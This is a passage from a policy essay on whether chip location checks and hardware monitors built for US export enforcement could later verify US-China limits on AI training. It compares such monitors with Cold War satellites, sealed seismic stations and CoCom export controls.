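where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and lose more time in network equipment.

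Delays can make a chip look farther away but never nearer, so a fast reply proves that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply could mean either a smuggled chip or a busy network. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Washington research centre, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which will usually identify the country but not the building.

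A smuggler who managed to copy the private key could have another computer near the server respond in place of the missing chip. Disconnecting the chip would be simpler, since many chips can work without the internet. The enforcers would then know only that it had stopped responding. The check also cannot identify who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without affecting the result.

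### China's response

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let the company resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already possible, but it published no evidence of a backdoor. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

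Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit them too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* recounts that before Beijing raised the idea of a kill switch, American legislators had proposed trackers that could also disable a chip remotely if an adversary used it illegally.

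The regulator may also have had commercial reasons, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. Beijing objects to being denied chips as well as to surveillance. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Chinese officials denounced the three chip measures as such a threat when Congress moved to put them into the defence bill in July 2026.

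### The case for reuse

Anyone verifying a limit on AI training would first need to know how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. American export officials are starting to collect part of this information. Daley, a computer scientist and university AI officer in Canada, describes an agreement that would use it. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. AI companies and data-centre operators would keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

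Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips a customer used, for how long and how much power they drew. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips, and considered these records usable now. Software that analyses such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested whether it would work against an operator who disguised the training.

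Meters inside the chip are much less developed. The H100 already counts its own operations and measures its power use, but its designers meant these counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, when the study appeared, they would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then China might be making more of its own chips, which would give designers in the United States and allied countries less chance to build monitors into most of the world's supply.

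The best argument for starting with export enforcement is that it could pay for chip monitors before any agreement needs them, just as governments built reconnaissance satellites for spying and later used them for arms control. But an export official wants to know which country a chip is in, while an inspector checking a training limit also needs to know what the chip computed. The studies and products so far are fairly good evidence that inventories and location checks can be reused to verify an agreement, but weak evidence that they can be relied on to check a limit on training.

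### Satellites, sealed seismometers and chip monitors

| | Reconnaissance satellite | Sealed seismic station | Monitor in an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts it? | Nobody | The watched state | The chip's owner, who may be in a third country |
| Can it disable what it watches? | No | No | Some designs could |
| Do both sides have one? | Yes, since 1962 | The plans gave stations to both | No |
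| What else could it reveal? | Anything visible from orbit, including targets | Very little | When and how an owner trains AI models |
| Can the watched state refuse it? | Only by attacking it or hiding from it | Yes | Yes, by not buying or by disconnecting the chip |

The biggest difference is that a monitor built into a chip could also disable it. A satellite might help an enemy aim a missile at a silo, but it could not switch the silo off. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. These would both meter the chip's use and be able to disable it. Each would hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would shut off essential circuits if the allowance ran out and nobody renewed the licence. Engineers could instead build a meter that only reports, but its host would need a way to confirm that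 it can do nothing else.

The United States and the Soviet Union each flew satellites over the other, so each risked retaliation if it interfered with the other's satellites. American data centres do not depend on Chinese chips, so China has no comparable monitor inside the United States. China could retaliate mainly in other areas, such as by restricting supplies of rare earths, but that would not give it information about American AI.

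Most chips with the new monitors will be in other countries, whose governments could forbid the monitors' reports or lose control of the sites. The American listening posts in Iran faced the same risk.

The sealed seismic stations resemble chip monitors more than satellites do, but they are a discouraging precedent because the two superpowers negotiated over them for years and installed none. A monitor inside a chip would be closer to commercial and military secrets than a seismometer in a borehole, and China would have to trust far more complicated American technology.

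Chips do have one advantage over seismometers. Chinese companies want them and might accept a monitor to get a better chip, whereas seismometers did not make Soviet factories more productive. But the H20 affair suggests that Beijing may override what Chinese companies want.

### Denial and observation

Satellites only informed the United States about Soviet missiles, whereas location checks on chips help enforce controls that are meant to reduce what China can build. If a check finds a chip in China, the owner or supplier may lose access to more chips. Moscow's promise not to interfere with satellites came with limits on American weapons, but China gets no American restraint in return, so it has no similar reason to leave an American tracker alone.

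Denying China chips can also leave the United States with less to observe. If American companies stop selling advanced chips to China, the monitors in newer models will send data from inside the country only if smugglers bring the chips in and leave them connected. Data centres that run Chinese-made chips, such as the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, will contain no American monitors.

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which worked in Paris from 1950 to 1994. By the end its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of restricted goods, which covered weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools.

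CoCom seems never to have served arms-control verification. Its target was the Soviet Union, and the treaties on strategic weapons gave it no role. It had no inspectors of its own and depended on members to police their companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of this in 1985, when an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it.

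The closest precedent dates from the breakup of the Soviet bloc. From 1990, CoCom eased its controls on Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in return for their adopting export controls of their own and allowing checks on how buyers used the goods. A government could in principle offer China a similar trade of technology for inspection. But the three countries were leaving the rival alliance at the time, and the checks protected Western technology without limiting Western weapons.

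### Designs that a host might accept

A government that can take a chip apart in a laboratory will probably be able to extract its secrets eventually. Ansari therefore argues for monitors that are tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. Like the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency, they would show afterwards that someone had opened or altered them, but they would not have to withstand every attack. This standard is much more realistic, but someone would still have to check the monitors for tampering, so they would reduce the number of inspections without replacing them.

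American and Chinese data centres could send the same kinds of reports to a joint body, with each government able to read what leaves its territory. This might answer the complaint that only one side is watching. The two governments would still have to agree on whose hardware to trust. Under the 1990 nuclear-testing protocol, the visiting side brought two identical sets of equipment, and the host could inspect the set that the visitors did not use. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory could choose some chips from each shipment and take them apart.

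The inspection would be far harder, though. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a security block like Petrie's needs fewer than 40,000, or less than one two-millionth of the total. Because a monitor can be so small, it is cheap to add, but a secret one would be hard to find. Both sides could study an open design, such as OpenTitan, but they would also have to confirm that the factory had built that design and added nothing else.

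A monitor could also report very little, such as one signed message a month confirming that the chip was in an agreed country or that a group of chips had stayed below a limit. The host would have to be able to read the message and check that its signature concealed nothing, a problem that Simmons found in the monitors of the 1970s. According to Daley, recent research has measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but has not shown that these methods would work against a hostile state. Limiting what a monitor reports also would not rule out an off switch, which the parties would have to ban separately and find a way to check for.

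### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement can fail because inspectors see too much. Daley argues that AI could make this problem worse, because software that gets better at finding a forbidden training run also gets better at inferring other things from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of failures could show how reliable a country's computing supply is. The inspected government must also consider what a rival will be able to learn from stored records in five or ten years, with better AI.

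A country that fears a monitor will expose its secrets might hand over less information. The other side would then be less sure that the country was complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would reveal more secrets and strengthen that fear. A monitor that catches more cheating can therefore make agreement harder.

Each step is plausible, and several happened during the Cold War. Soviet concealment seems to have grown in the 1970s as Moscow learned how good American satellites were, and opponents of a test ban used technical doubts to ask for more inspections. But Daley gives no case in which the whole cycle ended a negotiation. American satellites improved greatly between 1972 and 1991, and Moscow kept signing treaties that relied on them. The danger is probably greater for monitors inside chips, because a host that worries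 about what they reveal can keep them out.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. A monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else and let the watched side confirm what the system collected and kept. American and Chinese specialists could begin testing such systems together before their governments negotiate, as seismologists did for two decades before the test-ban treaty, but AI is changing too quickly for them to take that long. Filtering cannot control what a government infers by combining the reports with its own satellite photographs and intercepted messages.

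### Chips as a bargaining counter

Some American officials might hope to trade access to chips for Chinese limits on AI, with monitoring as part of the deal. Chatham House thinks hardware controls are poor leverage because smuggling weakens them and better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals, although evidence suggests that the controls did limit Chinese companies' computing power. Chatham House also argues that countries gain from using AI widely, often through smaller models that do not need the best chips.

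These are good reasons to doubt that the controls can stop Chinese progress, but the controls may still have value in a negotiation. If they are losing their effect, Washington might do better to trade them soon. It would also need to be able to deliver what it offered. Chatham House criticises American policy as inconsistent, and China would have little reason to accept monitors in return for a licence that the next rule might cancel. The AI Overwatch Act would make policy steadier but leave Washington less to trade, since it would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

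US-China talks have so far not produced limits that chip monitors could check. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side has explained how this would work. A location check could show that a chip was in a military data centre, but not whether an officer had made the decision.
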